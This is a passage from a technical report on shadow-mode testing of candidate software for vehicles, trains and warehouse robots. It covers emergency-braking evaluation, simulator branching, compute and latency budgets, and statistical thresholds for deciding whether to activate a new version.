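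A shadow run avoids the first problem, because both versions encounter the same rain and traffic. But it compares decisions, while the dashboard counts collisions. Tesla could connect the two by publishing, for one feature, what shadow mode predicted before activation and what happened afterwards. It doesn't appear to have published this, or how far any feature ran in shadow mode, how often it would have acted, or how many of those actions would have been mistakes. Without such figures, the size of the fleet is weak evidence of how well shadow mode works.

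### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking suits a shadow run best because it rarely triggers and each disagreement concerns one simple action. Even for this function, a shadow run measures the harm from unnecessary braking much better than the benefit from avoided crashes.

Suppose 1,000 cars run a candidate braking function in shadow mode, each driving 40 kilometres a day for 30 days. Over the total of 1.2 million kilometres, the candidate would have braked 60 times. In 48 of these cases, the car drove on at the same speed and nothing came near it, so engineers can classify them as false activations, a rate of one per 25,000 kilometres. Engineers should count events rather than individual commands, because the candidate may repeat its command many times in one scene when the car doesn't slow down.

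The other 12 cases are harder to classify. The log can contain any of these combinations:

| What happened on the road | Candidate would have braked | Candidate would not have braked |
|---|---|---|
| A crash | It might have prevented the crash or made it milder | It missed the danger, or braking could not have helped |
| The driver braked or swerved in time | It might have helped, or been unnecessary | It may have missed the danger, or been waiting for the driver to act |
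| No danger | False activation | Correct |

Most of the 12 will probably belong in the second row. Emergency braking is supposed to act late, when a driver is unlikely to manage alone. If the driver brakes first, the danger passes and nobody learns whether the candidate would have gone on to brake in time.

A logged crash gives better information, but someone still has to calculate what braking would have changed. Say a car hits a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour, and its driver never brakes. The candidate's command came 12 metres before the impact. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers 3 metres in that time and has 9 left. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been

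√(15² − 2 × 8 × 9) = 9 metres per second.

On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 metres per second squared, the result is 11.6. The car would have crashed in either case, though at a lower speed. If the command had come 20 metres before the impact, the car would have stopped in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. The estimate is fairly reliable because it covers about a second and involves one car on a straight line, but the log doesn't contain the avoided crash.

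Even when the function is active, engineers can't directly observe the crashes it prevents. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the driver may have been about to brake anyway. Engineers can estimate the benefit only by comparing crash rates between cars with and without the function, which requires letting it control some cars.

False activations also vary in how much harm they could do. A sudden stop on an empty road startles the passengers, but the same stop with a van 8 metres behind may cause a crash. The log should therefore include the distance and speed of the vehicle behind. Reviewers can then work out that, say, 5 of the 48 false activations would have happened with another vehicle dangerously close, although they can't tell whether its driver would have reacted in time.

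Tesla's European dashboard uses emergency braking as a sign of danger. In North America, emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in control than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This may mean that the system gets into fewer dangerous situations. But an activation can also be a false alarm, so the comparison depends on how often the braking function is wrong in each kind of driving. A shadow run of a newer braking function in both groups of cars could help check this.

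Engineers can study the physical effects of braking without a real obstacle. In *A Cloud-Vehicle Integrated Closed-Loop Testing Framework for Intelligent Chassis*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues connected a real vehicle to a virtual scene and tested when emergency braking activates. They report 89% accuracy in matching speeds between the scene and the vehicle. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a speed that is 11% too low would make the distance about 21% too short. The researchers present the method as a preliminary test before physical trials, which seems right at that accuracy.

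### Continuing a disagreement in a simulator

For most decisions, engineers can't work out the consequences with one formula. They can instead use a method called branching, in which they copy the real scene from the shadow run into a simulator at the moment of disagreement and let the candidate continue from there, with simulated road users who react to it.

Weber and colleagues propose a form of branching for recorded traffic, in which the candidate replaces one of the recorded cars. The other road users follow their recorded paths as long as the candidate drives much like the original car. Once the difference passes a threshold, behaviour models control the other road users. The car behind can then brake when the candidate brakes, which removes the false collision described above. Engineers can also return to a point before the candidate departs from the original car's driving and rerun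 the scene with changes such as more aggressive drivers.

The proposal uses drone recordings, since these show every road user in the area, including people hidden from the car. They also show where everyone was coming from and going to, which helps adjust the behaviour models. But a drone doesn't record what the car's cameras saw, so the simulator has to generate sensor data for the candidate. Weber and colleagues suggest recording from the drone and the car at the same time, which would also let them check the generated data.

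*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working platform at Tongji University in Shanghai that combines real cars on a test site with simulated traffic. When a safety driver takes over from the tested software, the platform sends the scene to a traffic simulator, where the software continues driving. The team calls this parallel deduction and uses it to find unnecessary takeovers.

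Cui and colleagues show one case, a left turn at a T-junction. As an oncoming car approached, the test car's safety driver took over, slowed down and let the other car pass at 19 kilometres per hour. When a simulation continued the drive with the software in control, the test car braked less and went first, and the oncoming car slowed down to let it pass. They conclude that the driver's intervention was inappropriate.

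That conclusion depends on how willing the simulated driver is to yield. Suppose the software goes first and crashes whenever the other driver doesn't yield. If 95% of simulated drivers yield but only 80% of real drivers would, 5% of the simulated branches will end in a crash, while the true figure is 20%. In the same paper's test of a different driving program, an oncoming car sped up from 9 to 12 kilometres per hour to claim the right of way, and the program failed to slow down. A single branch with a driver who yields is therefore weak evidence that a takeover was unnecessary. Engineers should run many branches with different drivers and report the share that end badly.

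Cui and colleagues cite a figure of 77% for the share of takeovers that drivers initiated without a system failure, to explain why unnecessary takeovers matter. They took it from two earlier studies of self-driving tests and did not measure it on their platform. It doesn't mean that 77% of takeovers were unnecessary, because software can head towards a cyclist without registering a failure, and a driver who intervenes then has prevented a crash. The 77% is the share of takeovers that would be worth branching, since the system's own fault reports don't explain them.

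Cui and colleagues compared the platform with real driving by repeating five kinds of scene, such as lane changes and roundabouts, on both. The correlations between the cars' movements were between 0.985 and 0.993, although movements on the platform oscillated more, mainly because of delays and simplified models of the other vehicles. The agreement is good, but the researchers had arranged the scenes to match, and the comparison didn't test whether a simulated driver, after a branch, makes the choice that a real one would have made.

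Engineers could use ordinary driving to test whether simulated drivers react like real ones. They can start simulations from logged moments when nobody took over, let the version that was in control keep driving, and compare the result with what really happened in the next few seconds. If simulated drivers yield in 95% of these cases and real drivers yielded in 80%, the simulated drivers yield too often. The check is less informative about a candidate that drives very differently from the version in control, since the log doesn't contain people's reactions to that candidate.

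Each branch also begins with an imperfect copy of the scene. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the whole world is simulated and the software can apply a proposed action to a copy of it, evaluate the result and undo the action. Engineers can't do this with a system in the field, because they have only the sensors' estimate of the scene. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even minor inaccuracies in a model can spread and significantly change a simulation's outcome. Engineers can check whether a result is fragile by slightly varying the starting positions. If the candidate passes safely from the estimated position but crashes when the oncoming car is half a metre closer, they can't count the branch as a success.

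For the warehouse arm, the main uncertainty in a branch is how the lower packages support each other, which a camera above the pile can't capture. Engineers would need to try several plausible arrangements of those packages for each image.

### Trains, ships, aircraft, warehouses and surgery

Little has been published on shadow runs outside road traffic, though railways have the clearest published plans. In *A testing strategy to limit field tests*, Spenneberg, Bauer and colleagues (2024) explain how the initiative Digitale Schiene Deutschland intends to test fully automated trains. Field tests are expensive because scheduled trains occupy the tracks and access is tightly regulated. Adding sensors to a train usually requires a new safety assessment and further approval before it can return to service.

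The initiative therefore mounts its equipment on a flat wagon, with sensors at the front in the same positions as on the future train. A locomotive pushes the wagon along a closed 5-kilometre track in Spandau, and testers place dolls shaped like people and animals near the track. The object detector receives live data from a moving vehicle, as in a shadow run, but the track isn't in ordinary service. The initiative has also made test runs on Hamburg's S-Bahn network. Spenneberg and colleagues report no counts of missed or false detections from either set of tests, and no comparison between the software's decisions and a train driver's.

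Trains should nevertheless suit shadow runs well. A train can't steer, so the software and the driver can disagree only about speed and stopping, and the train reaches the same places whichever is in charge. Object detectors are also among the components that shadow runs can test best. Once a train has the sensors and the approval to carry passengers, every scheduled journey could supply data without blocking a track. The detector would rarely encounter a person on the line, though, so tests with dolls on the closed track would still be necessary.

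There seems to be no public account of a shadow run of a learned component on a ship, aircraft or surgical robot that gives a stated design and a measured result. The large published trials of Amazon's warehouse arms compared methods that made real picks. They measured how well each method worked, but not whether a shadow run would have predicted it. Operators may have done shadow runs without publishing them, since the logs can reveal a product's faults and details of a customer's premises.

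## What it costs to run a candidate beside the active version

A current high-end robot computer can hold two versions of a 3-billion-parameter network in memory. Processor time and access to the shared memory are scarcer, and a candidate that uses too much of either can make the active version act late. Recording every camera image fills a drive within hours, but compression and selective recording mostly solve this. Across a fleet, the largest burden may be the time people spend reviewing cases where the two versions disagree.

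### A budget for the warehouse arm

Suppose the warehouse arm's network is a robot policy that controls the whole movement and has 3 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. One version then needs 6 GB for its weights, and two need 12 GB. The arm has three colour cameras that each take 30 images per second, with 640 by 480 pixels and 3 bytes per pixel. Together they produce

3 × 640 × 480 × 3 × 30 ≈ 83 million bytes per second,

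or about 300 GB per hour. NVIDIA's *back to school* page lists the memory of three computers from the company's Jetson range for robots:

| | Memory | Share needed for both versions' weights | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 150% | 102 GB/s |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 19% | 204.8 GB/s |
| AGX Thor | 128 GB | 9% | 273 GB/s |

Both versions fit easily on the two larger computers, but the smallest has room for only one. Copying the camera images for the candidate takes less than 0.1% of the bandwidth on any of them.

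The software also needs memory beyond the weights. In server tests, *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) measured 718 MiB for a program that had only started using the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the networks. A standby copy of a language model added 4.3 to 8.1 GiB per GPU, even though it shared its weights with the active copy. A retrained candidate normally can't share weights with the active version because they differ. But if engineers retrained only the last 0.5 billion parameters, the two versions could share the rest and would need 7 GB instead of 12.

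The robot policy server described in FastCrest's *policy versioning* sets a stricter limit. It will not load two versions if together they would use more than 70% of the GPU's memory. On a 16 GB card the limit is 11.2 GB, so the arm's two versions would be slightly too large. To load two versions, engineers must also switch off the feature that makes each new chunk of actions continue smoothly from the last, which can change how the robot moves under the active version even if the second never gets control. The documentation also lists a shadow option, but so far it only prints a warning.

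Time is a tighter constraint than memory. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, measured the longest delay in each simulated episode between sending an observation and receiving a chunk of actions. Two of their robot policies have about 3 billion parameters. GR00T N1.6 outputs 16 actions at a time and π0.5 outputs 10, so at 30 actions per second they have to run every 0.53 and 0.33 seconds. Dividing the average longest delay by this interval gives the share of the computer's time that each would take:

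| | Longest delay | One version | Two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 on Thor | 127 ms | 24% | 48% |
| π0.5 on Thor | 181 ms | 54% | 108% |
| GR00T N1.6 on AGX Orin | 207 ms | 39% | 78% |
| π0.5 on AGX Orin | 457 ms | 137% | 274% |

Either computer could run two copies of GR00T at this speed if the copies took turns. Thor is slightly too slow to do the same with two copies of π0.5, and AGX Orin is too slow for even one. These calculations leave out the robot's other software and any slowdown when both versions run at the same moment.

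Each call to the candidate also uses energy. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) estimates 13.7 joules of GPU energy per call for GR00T N1.7 and 31.7 for π0.5 on a workstation. At the call rates above, a candidate would add about 26 or 95 watts. That hardly matters for an arm on mains power, but a mobile robot that draws 100 watts from a 500 watt-hour battery would run for 4 hours with GR00T N1.7 as the candidate, or 2.6 with π0.5, instead of 5. A smaller policy in the same comparison used 2.07 joules per call.

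Slowing the GPU can save some of this energy. On AGX Orin, Jung and colleagues cut the energy per call by 24% to 32% with a lower clock speed, but each call took about twice as long. On Thor, the saving was only 1% to 4%. A lower clock speed would also slow an active version running on the same GPU, so it suits a candidate that has its own computer.

### What to store

The Thor developer kit comes with a 1 TB drive, which the arm's raw images would fill in under three and a half hours. Compressed video from the arm's three cameras, at an assumed 2 megabits per second each, takes 2.7 GB per hour and would fill the drive in about 15 days. Thor's video encoders can handle six 4K streams at 60 images per second, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025). The arm's three small streams contain less than 1% as many pixels per second.

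Compression discards fine detail, such as the creases in a plastic bag, and this may change a network's output. Engineers can check by running the same version on a few thousand images before and after compression. If its picks move by 1 centimetre on average, the compressed log is no use for studying disagreements of that size.

Triggered logging keeps only the moments that meet a condition. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes a vehicle system in which a program holds the latest signals in memory and tests the condition only when relevant new data arrive. For the arm, the condition might be that the two versions choose different packages. If this happens 20 times an hour and the software saves 10 seconds each time, it keeps 5.6% of the recording, which is 17 GB of raw images or 0.15 GB of compressed video per hour.

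A log that contains only disagreements can't show how often the versions agreed, or whether they were both wrong when they did. Engineers can keep every output from both versions because the numbers take up little space. If each action consists of seven 4-byte numbers, the outputs for every GR00T call take up about 6 MB per hour. The software can store these along with the triggered images and a small random sample of other images.

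### How the candidate can delay the active version

A candidate can make a robot less safe without sending a command, because it competes with the active version for the same hardware and can slow it down. Some robot policies tolerate little delay. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 from the network. Raising the network's delay to 60 milliseconds made the arm jitter and perform much worse.

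Jung and colleagues found a related effect in 43,200 simulated episodes in which robots kept moving while the network computed the next chunk of actions. When the robots carried out four to eight actions during that time instead of one or two, the success rate fell by as much as 56 percentage points, because each new chunk was based on an outdated image.

Two networks on the same computer can slow each other down just by pushing it close to its power limit. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two copies of an image classifier side by side on a Jetson Orin Nano. The computer approached its limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly dropped to nearly half. Many calculations then missed their deadlines. On an AGX Orin with a limit of 50 watts, the same setup caused very few misses.

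The number of programs running at once also matters. Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) found in *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* that a small classifier on an Orin Nano took 1 to 2 milliseconds per calculation with one or two copies running, about 30 times as long with four, and about 70 times as long with eight. They attribute this to the main processor (CPU), which had only three cores for heavy work, so the programs kept interrupting each other. A robot that runs three networks well might therefore slow down sharply when engineers add a candidate as the fourth. On an older Jetson with 4 GB of memory, four copies of a larger network used up the memory and made the computer restart.

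The candidate can also slow software that doesn't use the GPU, because the CPU and GPU on these computers share one memory. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured this slowdown on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with the same published memory size and bandwidth as Thor. Four typical robot tasks running on the CPU, including mapping nearby obstacles and estimating distances from two cameras, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model generated text on the GPU. The tasks didn't slow down on a server whose GPU has its own memory.

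The GPU can issue thousands of memory requests at once, and the CPU's few requests have to wait among them. The language model used memory heavily, since a model with 8 billion parameters reads about 15 GB for each token it generates. A robot policy with 3 billion parameters reads less, so it may interfere less. But robot policies also depend heavily on memory. When Jung and colleagues cut the memory's clock speed on Thor to less than a sixth, the policies' calculations took 3.3 to 4.7 times as long.

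Message queues are another possible bottleneck. Many robots pass data between programs with ROS 2, a set of software tools. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that for large messages, most of the delay comes from the underlying delivery software. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) advises keeping each message sent over a network within one packet, or five at most. One of the arm's raw images would need about 600 standard packets. If the software guarantees delivery, it has to keep images that the candidate hasn't yet received. If the candidate stalls for two seconds, the queue grows by 166 MB. A full queue can make the camera program wait, which also delays the active version.

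### Partitions, priorities and time limits

Engineers can reserve part of the GPU for each version. NVIDIA's Green Contexts do this in software by assigning each program its own group of GPU cores. When Martín and colleagues gave a network half of the Orin Nano's cores, its highest reliable speed fell by 38–45%. One network dropped from 58 images per second to 35. The active version loses this speed even while the candidate is idle.

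Programs running on separate cores still share memory. *PairSight* (2026) examined about 7,700 pairs of operations running on separate groups of cores and traced most of the interference to the shared cache and memory. Zhang and Ma limited the language model to 8 groups of GPU cores instead of 48, but this barely helped the robot tasks on the CPU.

Multi-Instance GPU is a hardware feature that divides the GPU's memory resources as well as its cores. In Martín and colleagues' tests on a server GPU, it almost eliminated missed deadlines for a medium-sized network, although some remained for larger networks at high speeds. Thor also has this feature, but its GPU shares memory with the CPU, so the server result may not apply to it.

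The CPU can be divided in a similar way. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Jiao*, tested a six-joint arm whose controller sends commands 1,000 times a second. When the controller shared the processor with camera software, the worst timing error was 321.5 microseconds. When it had its own cores and memory region, the worst error was 32.8 microseconds. The controller missed no cycles in either case, so the partition didn't prevent any failures in this test.

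Giving the active version a higher priority takes fewer resources, but the priority may take effect too late. On the DGX Spark, generating one piece of text took 69 to 74 milliseconds, while the robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds. If the GPU must finish one calculation before switching to another, a robot task may miss its deadline while it waits.

Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, therefore divides each network's calculation into groups of layers and can pause between them. It estimates how much delay each CPU task can tolerate and converts this into an amount of data that the GPU may read before the task finishes. For example, if an obstacle check normally takes 30 milliseconds, has a deadline of 50 milliseconds, and is delayed by 5 milliseconds for each gigabyte the GPU reads, a candidate with 6 GB of weights may read 4 GB and then has to pause before reading the rest.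 In their tests, Ripple was the only method that consistently kept missed CPU deadlines within the 2% target and also met the deadlines of a network that interprets images. It takes up one of the faster CPU cores.

All these protections can slow the candidate, so the log no longer shows how fast it would run if it controlled the robot. Engineers can measure that speed by running the candidate alone on the same kind of computer.

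The arm's engineers also need to check that the protections work before the robot moves. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) proposes an acceptance test that includes a requirement that 99% of calculations finish within 100 milliseconds on a device that runs ten times a second. The engineers could apply such a test to the active version while the candidate runs at full load and the motors are off. But 99% may be too lenient, because at GR00T's call rate it would allow about 67 late chunks an hour. The engineers should therefore also set a maximum delay.

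The measuring tool can distort the result. Chakraborty and colleagues' detailed profiler halved the speed of the networks it measured, so they used a lighter tool for their speed figures. During the shadow run, a few timestamps per call are enough. The software can stop the candidate as soon as the active version is late.

### Replacing control code in a running loop

Activation has a computing cost of its own, because the new version has to take over without making the robot miss a command. Lim and Clites (2026), in *LITHE*, show that even a cheap computer can replace control code in a loop that runs 1,000 times a second. They used a Raspberry Pi 4B with an expansion board, which together cost about $250, and divided the work among its four cores:

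1. One core handles the operating system and loads new code.
2. One runs only the control loop.
3. One runs slower software written in Python, such as a planner.
4. One exchanges messages with the motors.

To replace the controller, the loading core reads the new code into memory, prepares it, and sets a flag. The control loop checks the flag at the end of each cycle. If the flag is set, the loop changes the address of the function it calls, which takes a single processor instruction. The loading core then removes the old code. Values that must persist, such as the integrator's running sum, stay in a separate part of memory that the new code can read.

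Lim and Clites loaded the planner's core with heavy calculations for five minutes at a time. The control loop needed at most 98.3 microseconds to send a command, about a tenth of the time available. They then connected a one-joint arm and had a language model write three new controllers for it while it moved. Each took about 2.5 seconds to compile, but the loop missed no deadlines during the compilation or the swap. When they froze the planner for 1.5 seconds, the control loop kept holding the arm up.

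LITHE makes the replacement smooth but doesn't check whether the new code is any good. Lim and Clites recommend hardware limits on torque and speed when a controller's stability is unproven. They also warn that a new controller may need remembered values that the old one never computed, and that the heat from constantly busy cores can slow the processor.

The method suits small control functions. For the arm's network, the equivalent would be to load all 6 GB of the candidate's weights in advance and then change which version's output goes to the motors. A shadow run already has both versions in memory, so the switch would take almost no extra computation. Loading the weights is still demanding and should happen while the arm is stationary.

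### Simulator time and staff time

Qin and colleagues report that their staged sequence takes very little computing time. On one CPU core, the compatibility checks took 0.06 milliseconds per candidate, the sandbox test about 3 milliseconds and the shadow run about 4, for a total of roughly 7. With a physics simulator, the total rose to between 2 and 5 seconds. They conclude that running the tests takes far longer than judging the results, and they expect the time to grow with the complexity and number of tasks.

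These timings are a poor guide to performance on a real robot. A single call to GR00T on Thor can take 127 milliseconds, about 18 times as long as the whole sequence in the light simulation. A real shadow run also can't go faster than the robot works. If the arm makes one pick every five seconds, 1,000 picks take 83 minutes, however fast the computer is. The prototype also had no motors or cameras, so the timings leave out any delay the candidate might cause in the software that runs them.

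A sandbox test of the arm would need much more computing than the prototype's test. Each version takes 28 hours to clear 1,000 virtual piles of 20 packages at normal speed, so testing both takes 56 hours. Engineers can shorten this to under three hours by running 20 simulators at once.

Keeping the simulator accurate takes continuing work, and there seem to be no published totals for it. Ranawaka and colleagues needed five minutes of computing to reconstruct each object, so 300 new kinds of package would take 25 hours. Someone then has to correct each package's weight and friction. A new gripper or camera may also require another set of paired trials. Peng and colleagues ran 360 trials on a real arm, and at two minutes each, that many would occupy the arm and an operator for 12 hours.

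Reviewing the disagreements could cost more than the computing. If one arm works 20 hours a day and produces 20 disagreements an hour, and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews would take a person more than three hours a day. At an assumed $40 an hour, that costs about $133 a day. A complete second computer costs $3,499, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025), and the reviews would cost more than that within 27 days. A hundred arms would need more than 40 full-time reviewers.

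Software can reduce the review work by grouping similar log entries. *SDVDiag* (2026) shortened a vehicle system's logs by 61% on average by merging repeated entries. Reviewers can also start with disagreements that involve a safety rule, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how often the candidate's choice looks worse.

### Cheaper arrangements

Engineers can avoid much of the cost by giving up some of the evidence:

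| Arrangement | What it saves | What the engineers no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate on a server | Processor time, memory and heat on the robot | Whether it is fast enough on the robot's computer |
| Sample some tasks | Computing, storage and review time | Most rare failures |
| Run at a lower rate | Computing and energy | Responses to brief events, and normal behaviour of networks with memory |
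| Replay recordings later | All live computing by the candidate | Timing and effects of computer load |
| Equip a few robots | Hardware and review time for the others | Problems specific to the other robots and sites |

Running the candidate on a server removes most of its competition with the active version for the robot's hardware, but the robot then has to send its images to the server. One arm's raw images need 664 megabits per second, while compressed video needs about 6. *PhyAI* (2026) divides the delay between observation and action into sensing, transfer, queueing, calculation and the handover to the motor controller. A server adds network transfer and queueing, so a late output from the server doesn't prove that the candidate would be late on the robot.

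The robot could also partly process the images and send only the compact result. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) tested this split for vehicles. The split greatly reduced the upload and detected objects nearly as well as running everything on the vehicle. In a shadow run, the split avoids extra computing on the robot only if both versions share their first layers. Otherwise, the robot has to run the candidate's first layers as well.

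Sampling works better with whole tasks than with single images, because a network with memory needs the images in order. Its main drawback is that it misses most rare events. Suppose a certain kind of tear in a package causes a dangerous pick once in 14,400 picks, or about once a day for the arm. If the candidate runs on a random 5% of tasks, engineers will see the problem only once every 20 days on average. They can improve the odds by always including picks that were difficult for the active version, but they must report those separately from the random sample.

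A candidate object detector can run at a lower rate if it treats each image separately. At three images per second instead of 30, it would still process many images of a parked vehicle, but might miss a hand that is in view for a fifth of a second. For a robot policy designed to receive a new image every 33 milliseconds, the longer gaps would make everything appear to move ten times as fast. Part of its divergence from the active version would then be due to the unfamiliar timing.

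Replaying recorded data later uses the robot's computer only for recording, and engineers can run the candidate overnight. The replay gives the same outputs as a live shadow run if the recording preserves every image and the candidate's outputs don't depend on timing. If the candidate is slow, engineers can add delays measured on a real robot computer to the replay, but these won't reproduce every effect of a busy shift.

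Fitting a second computer to only a few robots can give the best evidence per dollar. The candidate then has its own processor and memory, so it can run at full speed with little effect on the active version. In a fleet of 100 arms, equipping five at the developer kit's price costs about $17,500, compared with $350,000 for all 100. Engineers should choose arms of different ages, at different sites and with different kinds of packages. Running the candidate on five new arms in one tidy warehouse would probably not show how it handles the worn suction cups and dusty lenses found elsewhere. The operator can also move the extra computers between arms every few weeks, which takes some labour but covers more of the fleet.

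## How much evidence an activation decision needs

The arrangements that use fewer resources all produce less evidence, so engineers need to know the minimum they can accept. A few dozen trials are usually too few to rule out a rare accident or confirm a small improvement. A shadow run records far more decisions, but many of them are made under nearly the same conditions.

### What a clean result rules out

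If a candidate fails each trial independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. A candidate with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once.

| Trials | Limit after no failures | Limit after one failure |
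|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A candidate that clears 30 piles in a row could therefore still fail on almost one pile in ten. Rare dangers take much longer to rule out. To show that fewer than one pick in 14,400 is dangerous, where 14,400 picks is about a day's work for the warehouse arm, the candidate would have to make about 43,200 real picks without a dangerous one.

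The upper limit on the violation rate holds only for the conditions tested. In Peng and colleagues' changed clutter task, 90 simulated runs without a violation would suggest a rate of at most 3.3%, but the real robot broke a rule in 53 of 90 runs.

### Telling two versions apart

Comparing two success rates, *p* and *q*, takes more trials than checking that one version rarely fails. The number needed for each version is about

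7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For success rates of 85% and 90%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 trials per version. For 88% and 90%, it gives about 3,800.

The warehouse arm could clear 680 piles in 19 hours, but researchers who reset every trial by hand rarely run that many trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies test a robot policy in only 20 to 40 trials. With 30 trials per version, engineers can reliably distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 90%, but not rates that are much closer together.

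Testing both versions on the same piles can reduce the number of piles needed. If 7% of the piles are cleared only by the candidate and 2% only by the active version, about 275 shared piles are enough to detect the 5-point difference. The reduction is smaller if a version's result on the same pile varies from run to run. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes three identical runs in which a robot agent completed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but the results of 20 tasks differed between runs. With that much variation, running 33 tasks once each could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 25 percentage points. Running each task three times would lower that threshold to 14 points.

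Engineers who check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the candidate is ahead are more likely to promote a candidate that is no better. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, calculated this effect for robot policies in a simulator. When Yu checked a standard paired test after every 100 episodes, it wrongly promoted such a candidate in 16.1% of cases, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

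Sequential tests allow repeated checks. One such test, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines for language models, starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each pile that exactly one version cleared, the engineers bet half the current stake on the candidate, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. They accept the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are 16 wins and 5 losses. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the engineers check.

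In Yu's calculations, a betting test wrongly promoted a candidate in 0.3% of cases and detected a true gain of 8 points in 61%. These rates hold only if both versions face the same conditions. When Yu added disturbances that affected each version separately, the error rate rose to between 12% and 51%. Testing one version on Monday and the other on Tuesday could have a similar effect if the light or the packages change overnight.

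### Why hours of shadow running are not independent trials

A shadow run on one arm records 14,400 decisions a day, but the arm has the same camera and suction cups throughout, and similar packages often arrive together. If *m* decisions share their conditions and the results of any two have a correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent trials. Even with *r* = 0.01, a day's decisions are worth only about 99. A longer run under the same conditions could never be worth more than 100, while one day on ten arms in different warehouses would be worth about 990. Engineers should therefore spread a shadow run over many arms, sites and weeks.

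*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues. A robot policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but in 0 of 8 from the same starting conditions after the lab was reorganised. More trials in the old lab would only have given a more precise estimate of a success rate that no longer applied.

Even a varied shadow run with no disagreements limits only the difference between the two versions. Suppose they make the same choices throughout 3,000 independent runs of 100 picks. The share of runs with any disagreement, *p*, is then at most about 0.1%. The candidate would therefore drop at most 0.1 more packages per run than the active version, by the limit *pT*. If the active version drops one package per run, according to its service record, the candidate drops at most 1.1.

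When the versions disagree, as they usually do, "clean" means only that the candidate's proposals triggered no alarm. The 3/*n* limit then applies to the rate of alarms in situations that the active version created, not to the rate of accidents.

### How selection and tuning spoil a test

Training often produces dozens of versions, and engineers naturally submit the one with the best score. On average, that score is higher than the version's true success rate, because luck probably helped it come out on top. If the true rate is 56.5%, scores on a 100-episode test have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The best score among 27 equally good versions will be about two standard deviations above the true rate. Yu calculated an average excess of 9.8 points.

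Something similar happened when Yu tried to improve a policy over 27 rounds. The best version scored 63% in its first 100 episodes but averaged 56.5% over 1,200. If the active version had averaged 60% over many episodes, engineers relying on the 63% would have replaced it with a worse version.

A simple remedy is to use one half of the tests to choose the candidate and the other half to compare it with the active version. The second half is no longer fresh once its results have influenced the next candidate, even if the engineers never look at the individual cases.

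Engineers can reuse tests if they demand stronger evidence each time. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) divides the permitted error among all the sequences of choices that could have occurred. If there were ten decisions with five candidates each, and three of the decisions led to a promotion, there are 120 × 5³ = 15,000 such sequences. The paper's general formula then requires at least 3.6 times as many trials as a single decision about one candidate, so buying a new set of test packages may be cheaper.

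Tuning thresholds creates the same problem. An engineer might try 20 settings of a fault detector on 20 recorded faults and keep one that catches them all. If every setting misses 10% of faults in the long run, each has a 12% chance of catching all 20. The chance that at least one setting does so is about 93%, assuming the settings miss faults independently. The perfect score would then be no evidence that the chosen setting is better than the others. For the same reason, the results Qin and colleagues got by trying stricter thresholds on their own planted faults need confirmation on new faults.

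Engineers who use a strict gate to avoid every bad upgrade should expect to lose some good ones. Yu had several methods choose among eight successive versions of one policy, then scored the choices on separate tasks. The strictest gate almost never promoted a version that wasn't an improvement, but its choices succeeded only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for simply taking the last version. The policy had improved steadily during training, which favours the last version, and Yu expects the comparison to reverse for a policy that gets worse late in training.

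### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to measure the error in a simulator's success rate and remove it. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in the simulator with the same kind of object in the same position. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result).

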